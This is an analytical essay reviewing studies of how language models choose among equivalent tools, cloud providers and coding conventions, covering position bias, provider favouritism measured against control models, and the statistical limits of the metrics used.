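The tools come from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers typically earn money for each request. To build the groups, the researchers searched for tools with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't do the same task as the rest, and checked the results by hand. They ended up with ten groups of five tools, for tasks such as forecasting the weather and converting addresses to coordinates. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests per group, and the researchers removed any that favoured one tool.

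Each model answered every request five times, which makes 500 choices per group. The researchers rotated the list between runs so that every tool stood first once. To see how this separates a preference for a tool from position bias, imagine one model that always picks tool A and another that always picks whichever tool comes first:

| Order of the list | Place of A, which the first model picks | Tool the second model picks |
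|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1st | A |
| B, C, D, E, A | 5th | B |
| C, D, E, A, B | 4th | C |
| D, E, A, B, C | 3rd | D |
| E, A, B, C, D | 2nd | E |

The first model picks tool A every time, so its choices are spread evenly across the list positions, 20% each. The second model always picks the tool listed first, which gives each tool 20% of its choices. The counts by tool and by position come from the same 500 choices. With only two options, rotation means running both orders.

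But rotation keeps the tools in the same cyclic order, so B comes straight after A in four of the five orders. A model that picks the first tool, or the second when A is first, would pick B 40% of the time and C, D and E 20% each, even though it has no preference for B. With random orders, it would pick each of the four 25% of the time. When Blankenstein and colleagues tried random orders with GPT-3.5-turbo, no tool's share moved by more than about ten percentage points.

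### Measuring the distance from an equal split

To turn the shares into a single score, the researchers used *total variation distance*. If Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to tool i, and there are K tools, the distance from an equal split is

δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

If a model's choices among five tools have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is 0.4 above the equal share of 0.2, and the others are each 0.1 below it. The absolute differences add up to 0.8. The score is half of that, 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the split equal. A model that always picks the same tool out of K gets the maximum score of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.8 for five tools and 0.5 for two. Scores for groups of different sizes are therefore comparable only after dividing each score by the maximum for its group.

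The same formula can measure position bias. A model that always takes the first tool scores 0 for tool bias and 0.8 for position bias, and a model that always takes tool A scores 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias. Blankenstein and colleagues also report the average of the two scores, but it is 0.4 for both of these models, so the separate scores are more useful.

The tool-bias and position-bias scores also constrain each other. If a model picks A every time, rotation guarantees a position bias of 0, even if the model would take the first tool on the list once A was gone. In the study, groups with high tool bias tended to have low position bias, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that models fall back on position when no tool stands out. That may be right, but the way the scores are calculated would produce some of this pattern anyway.

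#### Why small samples inflate the score

Chance differences from an equal split can't cancel out in this formula, because it treats too many and too few choices alike. If an unbiased model makes five choices among five tools, it scores 0 only if it happens to pick each tool once, which has a probability of about 4%. Its average score depends on the number of choices:

| Independent choices among five tools | Average score of an unbiased model |
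|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |

Researchers in other fields know this problem well. Mazza and Punzo (2015), in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections*, proved that a similar measure of segregation is never too low on average. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) demonstrates the same effect for a related distance by comparing samples from identical distributions. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, showed that the worst-case error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the sample size, and that an equal split is essentially the hardest baseline to measure against.

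The inflation is smaller for a model with strong preferences, because the errors mostly cancel when every share is well above or below 20%. A researcher can check for inflation by simulating an unbiased model with the same number of choices and comparing its score with the tested model's.

With 500 choices per group, noise explains little of what Blankenstein and colleagues found. Even if an unbiased model made the same choice all five times for each request, leaving only 100 independent choices, it would score 0.08 on average. Scoring each request separately would have been a mistake, because each has only five choices.

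### Results by model

These are the scores averaged over the ten groups:

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A model would have a tool bias of 0.37 if it picked one tool 57% of the time and divided the rest of its picks evenly among the others. DeepSeek has the lowest tool bias and the highest position bias, so the ranking of the models depends on which score is used. The scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment, but the repeats used the same tools and requests. Any claim about other kinds of tool would be based on a sample of ten groups.

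All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in August and September 2026 and still found strong position bias. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning or set it to the minimum, so models that compare the tools at length might behave differently.

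Both studies tested one request at a time. According to *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, models in longer conversations tend to reuse a tool they have already picked, sometimes even when it is the wrong one. An arbitrary first choice could then affect many later ones.

### What drives the choices

Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features of the tools that predict how often models pick them. They conclude that the best predictor is how closely a tool's description matches the request. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 21 correlations for three models, two have p-values below 0.05, and neither remains significant after Holm's correction. A regression on seven features explained 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices, which is about what seven irrelevant features would explain by chance with only 50 tools. It explained 39% for ToolLLaMA,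 the best case.

Changing the text is a stronger test, because the tools themselves stay the same. The researchers measured the total variation distance between a model's choices before and after each change, so the baseline here is the model's own earlier behaviour. For Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Replacing the descriptions of all the tools and their parameters with random text gave a distance of 0.45.
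- Scrambling only the favourite tool's description gave 0.42.
- Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools gave 0.34.

Scrambling or shuffling the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

Scrambling the description of a model's favourite tool is a poor test for bias, because a model has good reason to avoid a tool whose description makes no sense. Swapping two tools' descriptions is more informative because both still make sense. The swap reversed the tools' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another, so descriptions can't fully explain the preferences.

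When the researchers removed all meaning from the tool descriptions, Gemini's tool bias rose from about 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43. It should have fallen if the wording of the descriptions had caused the uneven choices. The choices must have depended on something else, possibly the parameter names, which the researchers left unchanged.

Li and colleagues found that the name of a single input can strongly affect which tool a model picks. They offered models two email tools that were otherwise identical. When they renamed one tool's `to` input as `recipient_id`, the models picked that tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When they renamed it `receiver`, the models picked that tool in 35% to 51%. An ID suggests an account number instead of an email address, so a model that can't see the tools' code has some reason to avoid the tool with `recipient_id`. In a follow-up test, adding a short description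 of each input to both tools brought the choices back close to an equal split.

#### Training on one tool's text

To test whether exposure in training can create a preference, Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. Before this training, the model picked the tool in 0.6% of runs. It picked the tool in 12.2% of runs after a third of the training and in 12.8% at the end.

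This is a twentyfold increase, but the tool still got less than its equal share of 20%, so by the study's own measure, the training made the model's treatment of this tool less biased. An equal-split baseline measures how uneven the choices are, but it can't identify where a preference came from. Here, a preference the researchers had planted offset an older one against the same tool. A control run with the same amount of text on another subject would show how much of the rise came from mentioning the tool and how much from extra training of any kind.

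### Filtering, then choosing at random

In the proposed remedy, a second model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and a program picks one of them at random instead of leaving the choice to the original model. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

A random draw gives every tool that passes the filter the same chance, so any remaining bias would have to come from the filter. On 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable. But it dropped 11% of the suitable tools, and 23% when only two were suitable. Its list was exactly right for 69% of requests. If the filter regularly drops the same tool, the random draw doesn't help that tool's developer.

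The remedy also requires an extra model call for every request. More seriously, random choice ignores any differences in quality among the tools that pass the filter. Blankenstein and colleagues measured whether the filter kept the right tools, which doesn't show whether users got equally good answers.

The choice among interchangeable tools can affect accuracy. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) reports a test with three services that answer the same questions with accuracies of 64%, 52% and 12%. A filter that checks only what job a service does would keep all three, and choosing among them at random would give an average accuracy of 43%. The researchers made this set uneven on purpose. Among three real web-search services, two differed by only about one point in average answer quality, and on 85 of 200 questions the choice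 of service made no difference.

### Are the tools equally good?

Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as favouring tools for reasons unrelated to their relevance or usefulness, but their score counts every departure from an equal split, whatever the reason. So a model that always picked the fastest and most accurate tool would get the maximum score of 0.8.

The checks by GPT-4 and by hand establish that all five tools in a group should be able to do the task, but not that they are equally fast, cheap or reliable. The search services that Chu and colleagues tested differed in all of these respects, although they accept the same requests. *BiasBusters* may include a similar case. One weather tool still got too few calls after the remedy, and the researchers suggest that the model may have had trouble using it even when it was the only tool available.

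An equal split is easier to defend as a way to divide business among developers than as a way to serve users. In some groups, models picked one tool ten times as often as another, and the developers' income depends on the number of requests. If the tools really are equally good, a marketplace might reasonably want to divide the requests evenly. Users don't have this reason to want an even split, because always taking the first of five identical tools does them no harm, and if the tools differ in quality, they would want the best one.

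*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which uses the same measure on artificial personas, notes that measuring distance from a reference doesn't make that reference the truth.

### Concentration and agreement

In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, a study of coding agents, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the equal split altogether. They published their plan in June 2026, before collecting any data. They will give Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 25 tasks from five programming projects, in Python and JavaScript, and record whether each agent writes a feature itself or imports a library. One hypothesis is that agents have systematic preferences when their instructions favour libraries but don't name any.

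For each decision point, Lulla and colleagues will report the share of choices that go to the most popular library, and whether that library is the same for both agents and both languages. They won't test the choices against an equal split, because candidate libraries are rarely equally suitable. The hypothesis succeeds if, for most decision points, the share is above 50% and the most popular library is the same across agents and languages.

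The top share measures concentration without assuming anything about suitability. It can also distinguish patterns that have the same total variation distance from an equal split. For example, shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% have the same distance as shares of 40%, 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%, but the top shares are 60% and 40%. Neither measure can show that the concentration is unjustified, since a library that is clearly the best choice should have a share near 100%.

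Agreement between agents makes it less likely that a favourite is due to chance or to a quirk of one agent. But two agents may agree because a library is good or because it appeared often in both agents' training data. The same doubt applies to *BiasBusters*, where five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools, and to any other comparison between models that share a default.

The plan also has a practical problem. It calls for one session per agent, language and set of instructions, so each decision point will yield at most four choices of library. Python and JavaScript often have different libraries for the same job. In the protocol's own example, the Python option for reading web requests is h11 and the JavaScript option is http-parser-js. If both agents picked these, they would agree completely within each language, but no library would be chosen in more than 50% of the four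 sessions, and the hypothesis would fail at that decision point. Scoring each language separately would avoid this but leave only two choices per decision point. The researchers do plan to increase the number of runs to three if repeated sessions often disagree about whether to use a library at all.

A more direct way to detect a default is to change what the task needs. Li and colleagues gave models two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly picked whichever tool came first, and picked the one that could send a copy about half the time. When the request asked for a copy, all five models picked the right tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. But when the right tool used the misleading name `recipient_id` for the address, three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials, and otherwise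 called a tool that couldn't send the copy.

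## Code that favours the model provider's own services

Several companies that make language models also sell services for programs to use, such as file storage, translation and speech recognition. If Google's Gemini writes a program that calls Google's speech recognition, Google may gain a paying customer. But a model from a company with no such service to sell might have written the same program, because Google's service is well known. It is therefore better to compare how often Gemini chooses Google with how often other companies' models do so for the same task than with an equal split between providers, which doesn't account for how well known each service is.

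### An early study without controls

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report that one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a speech-recognition program built on Dragonfly, a free framework. The model rewrote the program to use Google's speech recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same request, only fixed the bug.

The researchers then tested seven models on 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, such as cloud hosting and payment processing, each with at least five competing services. Some prompts asked for a new Python program. The others supplied a program that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java or make some other change.

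Zhang and colleagues measured concentration in the new programs with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80. The index depends on how many providers are counted, and the researchers counted any that appeared in at least one model's responses. A model that divides its choices evenly between two providers scores 0 if they are the only two counted, but 0.8 if other models used eight more.

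When the prompt supplied a program, the models replaced the service it used with another provider's in 2% of responses. Google's services were the most common replacements but accounted for only 15% of the swaps.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had services in 15 of the scenarios. In these, only Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 leaned towards Google over Amazon. Meta makes Llama, so Gemini's lean towards Google may not be favouritism towards its own maker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on good examples of code for its own services. They had no designated control models to test this against, and they say that comparing models wasn't their aim.

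Market share isn't an adequate baseline either. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft's Azure has 23% of the cloud market, but Azure appeared in only 2% of the models' cloud-hosting programs.

### Using other models as the baseline

Catal, Wolf and colleagues added the missing controls in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026). Their benchmark, VIBench, measures what they call vertical integration bias. The name comes from economics, where vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. Here the stages are the model that writes the code and the services the code uses.

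The researchers tested ten affiliated models, two each from Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI. They grouped OpenAI with Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure. They used DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast as unaffiliated controls, although Mistral has partnered with Microsoft since 2024.

VIBench has 20 scenarios in which several providers offer comparable services, such as storing files or passing messages between programs. Each scenario has four subtasks, and each subtask comes in three prompt styles:

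- a plain request for code
- a partly written program with gaps to fill
- a request with a list of suitable services in random order, which the model may use or ignore

Each model wrote 1,200 programs, five for each prompt. The prompts call for an outside service, so the benchmark measures which provider a model chooses, not whether it would have used one.

#### The estimator

For each scenario, Catal and colleagues take the model's selection rate for its own provider and subtract the controls' rate for the same provider:

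difference = model's rate − controls' rate

They then average the differences over the scenarios, weighting each scenario by its number of outputs. Here is an example with invented numbers for a Google model and three scenarios of equal size:

| Scenario | Model uses Google | Controls use Google | Controls' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 80% | 70%, 65%, 45% | 60% | +20 points |
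| Translation | 90% | 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | 0 |
| File storage | 20% | 5%, 10%, 15% | 10% | +10 points |

The estimate is +10 points. The model uses Google most often for translation, but this adds nothing to the estimate because the controls use it just as often.

If a program names several providers, they share the credit equally. Suppose 45 of the model's 60 messaging programs use only Google and 6 use both Google and Amazon. The 6 count as 3 for Google, so the model's rate is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Equal sharing keeps any program from counting more than once, but it gives a provider an equal share of the credit even if that provider supplies only a minor part of the program.

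A program with no recognisable provider counts as zero for every provider. About 22% of the programs by Granite 4.0 H Tiny, an IBM model, appear to be of this kind, which lowers the model's measured rate for every provider, including IBM.

#### Checking the labels

Software identified the providers by searching the programs for library names, service names and web addresses. To check the labels, two researchers independently labelled 400 randomly chosen outputs and agreed on 373. After settling the other 27, the team used the results to improve the search rules, which then matched the human labels on 397 of the 400.

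This 99% is probably optimistic, because the team improved the rules on the same outputs it used to test them. Some services are also hard to tell apart because they use the same Python library, as IBM's messaging service and Confluent's do. A few mislabelled programs would matter little for Google's results but could matter for IBM's, where the measured effects are below 3 points.

#### What the bootstrap resamples

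To estimate uncertainty, Catal and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples prompts, keeps each prompt's five programs together and recalculates the controls' rates for each resample. The bootstrap doesn't keep the 12 prompts from each scenario together. If a model's choices are similar across a scenario's prompts, the resulting intervals will be too narrow for claims about scenarios outside the benchmark.

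### Results for single programs

The controls' rate in the table is the average of the three controls' published rates, so rounding makes some differences off by 0.1.

| Model | Own provider | Model's rate | Controls' rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 |
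| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | 3.3% | 0.3% | +3.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | 2.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 |

Six of the ten models used their own provider's services significantly more than the controls did, after correction for multiple tests. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite, used them significantly less, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. The average difference across all ten models is only +3.0 points.

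A difference in percentage points can make a preference for a rarely used provider look small. Granite 4.0 H Small's excess for IBM is only 2.9 points, but the model chose IBM about 16 times as often as the controls did.

The results also depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess was 31 points for plain requests and 29 for programs with gaps. With a list of services, it used Google slightly less than the controls did. But the list raised Nova Pro's excess from 5 points to 17, so listing alternatives isn't a general remedy. Qwen3 Coder Flash had no excess without the list and 9 points with it, perhaps because it rarely uses Alibaba's services unless the prompt mentions them.

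Catal and colleagues also varied the affiliated provider's position in the list for four of the models. Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in 22% of programs when IBM was listed first and 2% when it was listed last. Nova Pro showed the opposite position bias, choosing Amazon in 24% of programs when Amazon was listed first and 47% when it was listed last. When the list left out the affiliated provider, the four models used it in only 0.7% of programs, even though the prompt allowed any suitable service, so leaving it out was enough to override any preference for it.

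### What subtracting the controls removes

Subtracting the controls' rate removes any influence that affects all the models equally, such as a service's popularity. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, for example, reports that models succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. This could lead any model to choose popular services, whoever made it.

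The subtraction doesn't remove differences between models that have nothing to do with affiliation. The same estimator also gives large differences for models that Google didn't make. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google in 44.7% of its programs, 16.5 percentage points more than the controls. That excess is nearly as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, even though Amazon competes with Google. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google 13.5 points more than the controls. A large difference for a single model is therefore weak evidence that affiliation is the reason.

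For each of the five providers, the model that used its services most, out of all 13, was one of its own. Randomly shuffling the affiliations among the models would produce this pattern about once in 4,800 shuffles. That figure is only a rough guide, because the test was suggested by the results and models from the same company aren't independent. Even so, affiliation probably matters for at least one of the providers.

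#### Only three controls

The controls have preferences of their own. Grok-4.1 Fast used Google in 19% of its programs and Mistral Large 3 in 34%. The estimates change a lot if only one control serves as the baseline:

| Model | Compared with DeepSeek | Compared with Mistral | Compared with Grok | Compared with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +15.0 | +13.3 | +28.1 | +18.8 |
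| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −8.2 | −9.9 | +4.9 | −4.5 |
| Nova Pro | +8.7 | +22.4 | +5.6 | +12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +6.4 | +8.1 | +9.2 | +7.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to favour Google when Grok is the baseline and to avoid it when either of the other two controls is used. The published confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of baseline, because they treat the three controls as fixed. If the controls were instead a random sample of unaffiliated models, the 95% interval around their 28% average use of Google would run from about 8% to 48%.

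The 11 models not made by Google, including the three controls, used Google's services in 28.4% of programs on average, almost the same as the controls alone. This makes it less likely that the controls are unusual. The other eight models are affiliated with other providers and aren't neutral, since a preference for Amazon or IBM leaves fewer programs for Google.

The controls aren't entirely neutral either. One scenario asks for a program that calls a language model over the internet, a service that DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which makes Grok, all sell. If each control chose its own maker's service, the baseline for every other provider would fall. But this is only one scenario in 20, so the effect would be small. If the controls would otherwise have used Google 28% of the time in that scenario, their overall Google rate would drop by 1.4 points.

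#### Affiliation and its possible causes

Even if affiliation makes a difference, the estimator can't show how. Google might have trained Gemini on more of its own documentation or rewarded the model for using Google's services, and either could produce the same code. Catal and colleagues therefore make no claim about intent or a mechanism inside the models.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) varied what a model was told about its identity without changing its training. They asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with the names GPT and Gemini. When the prompt didn't identify the model, its answers favoured GPT 53% of the time, close to chance. They favoured GPT 94% of the time when the prompt said the model was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when it said the model was Gemini.

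Matching words is very different from writing code, but the same method would work with VIBench. Researchers could tell Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was Amazon's Nova and count how often its code still used Google's services. If the rate didn't change, the model's stated identity would be an unlikely cause and its training a more likely one.

Another possible baseline is quality. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI models, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the results justified. This baseline allows a model to recommend its maker's product when that product is the best, but it requires benchmarks that measure what users need, and VIBench has no such scores for its cloud services.

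Comparing two affiliated models without a neutral control is less informative. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) reports that Claude Code chose Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript, in 63% of 30 responses, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may favour Bun, Codex may avoid it, or both may be true. Amplifying describes the gap as a correlation that differences in training data could also produce.

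### Larger effects in agent workflows

Catal and colleagues also tested seven of the affiliated models and the three controls as coding agents, using OpenCode, a program that lets a model create and edit files. Each model was run 200 times and had to produce a project of ten files each time. Four of the files repeated the subtasks from the first experiment, so the researchers could compare the two settings.

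All seven affiliated models used their own provider significantly more than the controls did in these four files. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess, 39.2 points, followed by Nova Pro with 30.8 and GPT-5.4 Mini with 18.2.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's use of Google rose from 24% in the first setting to 49% in the second, while the controls' use rose only from 28% to 32%. The difference between Gemini and the controls went from −4.5 points to +16.3. The model and its maker were the same in both settings, so affiliation alone doesn't determine whether a model uses its own provider's services more or less than other models do.

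A larger difference can come from a change in the controls rather than in the affiliated model. GPT-5.4's excess rose from 0.5 to 6.9 points even though its use of OpenAI and Microsoft services fell slightly, from 27.7% to 26.8%, because the controls' use of these services fell further, from 27.2% to 19.9%. A study that uses other models as a baseline should therefore publish the rates for both the affiliated model and the controls, as this one does.

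The two settings also differ in their mix of prompts, because the agents had no programs with gaps to fill. Comparing prompts of the same style shows that the increase has no single pattern:

| Model and prompt style | Single programs | Agent workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain request | +30.9 | +39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, list of services | −3.5 | +39.1 |
| Nova Pro, plain request | +4.9 | +51.0 |
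| Nova Pro, list of services | +16.8 | +10.6 |

Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase comes from prompts that list the services. For Nova Pro, all of it comes from plain requests.

The researchers repeated the agent experiment with different software, the OpenAI Agents SDK. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess was nearly unchanged at 37.2 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 8.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus went from +3.3 to −0.9. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't complete all its runs with this software, so the baseline also changed somewhat.

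### Do early choices persist?

Four other files in each project had different jobs from the main task. In a messaging project, for example, they summarised results, checked text for unsafe content, translated messages and stored records. None of these jobs required the provider that handled the messages. Catal and colleagues took the runs in which the first file used the model's own provider and measured that provider's share of the four later files:

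| Model | Runs whose first file used its own provider | Provider's share of later files in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 149 of 197 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 81 of 198 | 79% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9 of 198 | 78% |
| Nova Pro | 109 of 193 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 of 198 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 of 195 | 51% |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 7 of 162 | 14% |

The researchers interpret the high rates as a possible path to lock-in, where a customer depends on one provider and finds it hard to leave. But the rates alone don't show that the first choice influenced the later ones. If Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google for 90% of later files whatever the first file used, the table would look the same. The paper doesn't report the share for runs whose first file used another provider. All seven rates are significantly above zero, but zero isn't a useful baseline for a provider that a model often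 uses anyway.

Even a large gap between the two kinds of run wouldn't prove that the first file influenced later ones. Suppose a model uses Google for 90% of files in half of the projects and 10% in the other half, because of some difference between the projects such as the wording of the prompt. Within each project, it chooses a provider for each file independently. When the first file uses Google, the project is probably from the first half, so 82% of later files use Google too. When the first file uses another provider, only 18% do, which makes a gap of 64 points.

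The prompt describes all ten files at once, so an agent may choose one provider for the whole project before it writes anything. This would often be sensible, since a single provider means one account, one set of passwords and one bill.

Some of the rates also come from very few runs. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba for the first file only nine times, and the 95% interval for its persistence is 44% to 100%. Each prompt had five runs, so as few as two prompts could have produced all nine.

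A fairer test would take the first choice away from the model. Researchers could write two working versions of the first file, one using Google and one using Amazon, and give each agent one of them at random. Any difference in the later files beyond chance would then be due to which version the agents received.

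## Reversing the conventions of the existing code

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents' default choices on small matters of style. They then rewrote the surrounding code to favour the opposite choice and gave the agents the same task again. The agents followed the rewritten code in 359 of 360 runs.

### One task with two right answers

The researchers used Flask, a Python framework for web applications, to build a small program for managing tasks and projects. It has six *endpoints*, the addresses at which a web program accepts particular kinds of request, and each is in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. An agent has to add another endpoint that returns a single task.

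The request leaves several details open, and Zhu and colleagues studied six of them:

| Detail | "Baseline" | "Alternative" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a number, `1` | text, `"1"` |
| Field name | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a yes-or-no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the response | the task's fields alone | the same fields inside `data` |
| Missing task | return the error directly | raise an error for shared code to handle |
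| Label for a priority level | a chain of `if` statements | a lookup table |

Hidden tests check whether the new endpoint works, and they accept both options in each pair. A separate script then records which option the agent used. Tests tied to one solution, like some in SWE-bench Verified, would have failed every agent that chose the other option.

The study needs no reference answer. The tests check correctness and accept either option, and the study compares the agent's choices with those it makes under other conditions, so no single programmer's taste affects the result. The drawback is that the researchers have to think of both options in advance, and a response that uses neither, or mixes them, can't count for either. Only two of the 3,240 runs that measured defaults and the effect of existing code produced such a response.

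In this study, "baseline" is just a name for one of the two options. Zhu and colleagues assigned both names before running any agent, without regard to which option the agents might prefer. With 15 runs and two options, one option always has a majority, even if an agent chooses at random. If they had instead picked out the majority option in each set of 15 runs after seeing the results, those options would have averaged about 60% of the runs by chance alone.

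### Defaults without examples

In the first stage, the researchers deleted all six endpoints and kept only the data definitions and setup code. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol, 15 times on each pair.

In each pair, all four agents had the same default, and 359 of the 360 runs followed it. The default was the "baseline" option in five pairs and the lookup table in the sixth. Every run passed the tests.

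However, the repository still contained some code, which stored identifiers as numbers and used the name `project_id`. The agents returned both unchanged, so they may have agreed partly because they all saw the same code. Zhu and colleagues also point out that each default is the most direct way to do the job, so the agents may have chosen the defaults as much for simplicity as out of habit.

### The same task with the code reversed

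In the second stage, the researchers restored the six endpoints and rewrote only the detail under study. When all six files used the opposite of the agents' default, 359 of 360 runs followed the files. The agents used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of 60 when every endpoint had a chain of `if` statements.

The files favoured one option in some runs and the other option in others. Across the six pairs, agents used the "alternative" in 0 of 360 runs when all the files used the "baseline", and in 359 of 360 when all the files used the "alternative". The prompt was the same in both cases, so only the code can explain the difference. If the files had only favoured text identifiers, a switch to text might have come from something else that changed between the stages, such as the prompt.

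The prompt didn't name an option, so it couldn't favour either one. But it told the agents to follow the existing conventions, which may still explain why they followed the code so closely. The result therefore measures how well agents carry out that instruction, and they might copy the code less often without it.

A second experiment suggests that agents don't always copy existing code. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a series of small functions in a project whose existing code consistently followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents. When that code was their only guide, the agents used the same form in 33% of decisions. The experiment had no condition without example code, so we can't tell how much the code changed the agents' choices.

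Coding products often include a similar instruction in ordinary use. Amplifying quotes a system prompt for Claude Code (text the software gives the model before the user's request) that tells the model to follow existing patterns and use existing libraries. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5.3-Codex also tells agents to follow a codebase's conventions and explain any departure. Studies of agents in existing projects therefore measure the model and these instructions together.

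### Which examples the agents followed

Real projects are rarely consistent, so Zhu and colleagues also mixed the two options. They kept the three project endpoints on the baseline and switched one, two or all three task endpoints to the alternative. Use of the alternative rose from 0% with no endpoints switched to 21% with one, 49% with two and 96% with three.

The reverse arrangement had very little effect. When all three project endpoints used the "alternative" and the task endpoints didn't, agents adopted it in 13 of 360 runs, or 4%. Seven of those 13 runs used the lookup table, which was already the agents' default.

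The agents hadn't simply failed to read the project files. In all 45 runs where Sonnet chose an identifier format and some project files used text, those files were available to the model, and the conflict was discussed in 22 of the transcripts. But the task files were both closer to the new endpoint and more relevant to it, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

It also has no condition in which project files are the only examples. A programmer adding the first endpoint for a new kind of data has no local files to follow, and agents in that position might copy the other endpoints much more often. There is some evidence that project files matter. When only the task files put the response inside `data`, Sonnet did so in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the project files did too, both agents did so every time.

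#### Separating the number of examples from their place

Either the number of examples or which files contained them could have caused the increase from 21% to 49% to 96%. In the main experiment, a single example was always in the file that lists tasks, so adding a second example changed both.

To separate the two, the researchers kept the number fixed and moved the examples between files. These are the counts out of 15 runs for three combinations of detail and agent:

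| Files with the "alternative" | Identifier, gpt-6-sol | Identifier, Opus | Field name, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Create and update | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Create and list | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Update and list | 15 | 15 | 9 |

For gpt-6-sol, two examples could produce anything from 0 to 15 text identifiers, depending on which files they were in. For Sonnet, one example in the list file influenced field names more than two examples in the other files. Placement had no clear effect on Opus. The percentages from the main experiment therefore depend on which files the researchers happened to change, and don't give a general rate for one or two examples.

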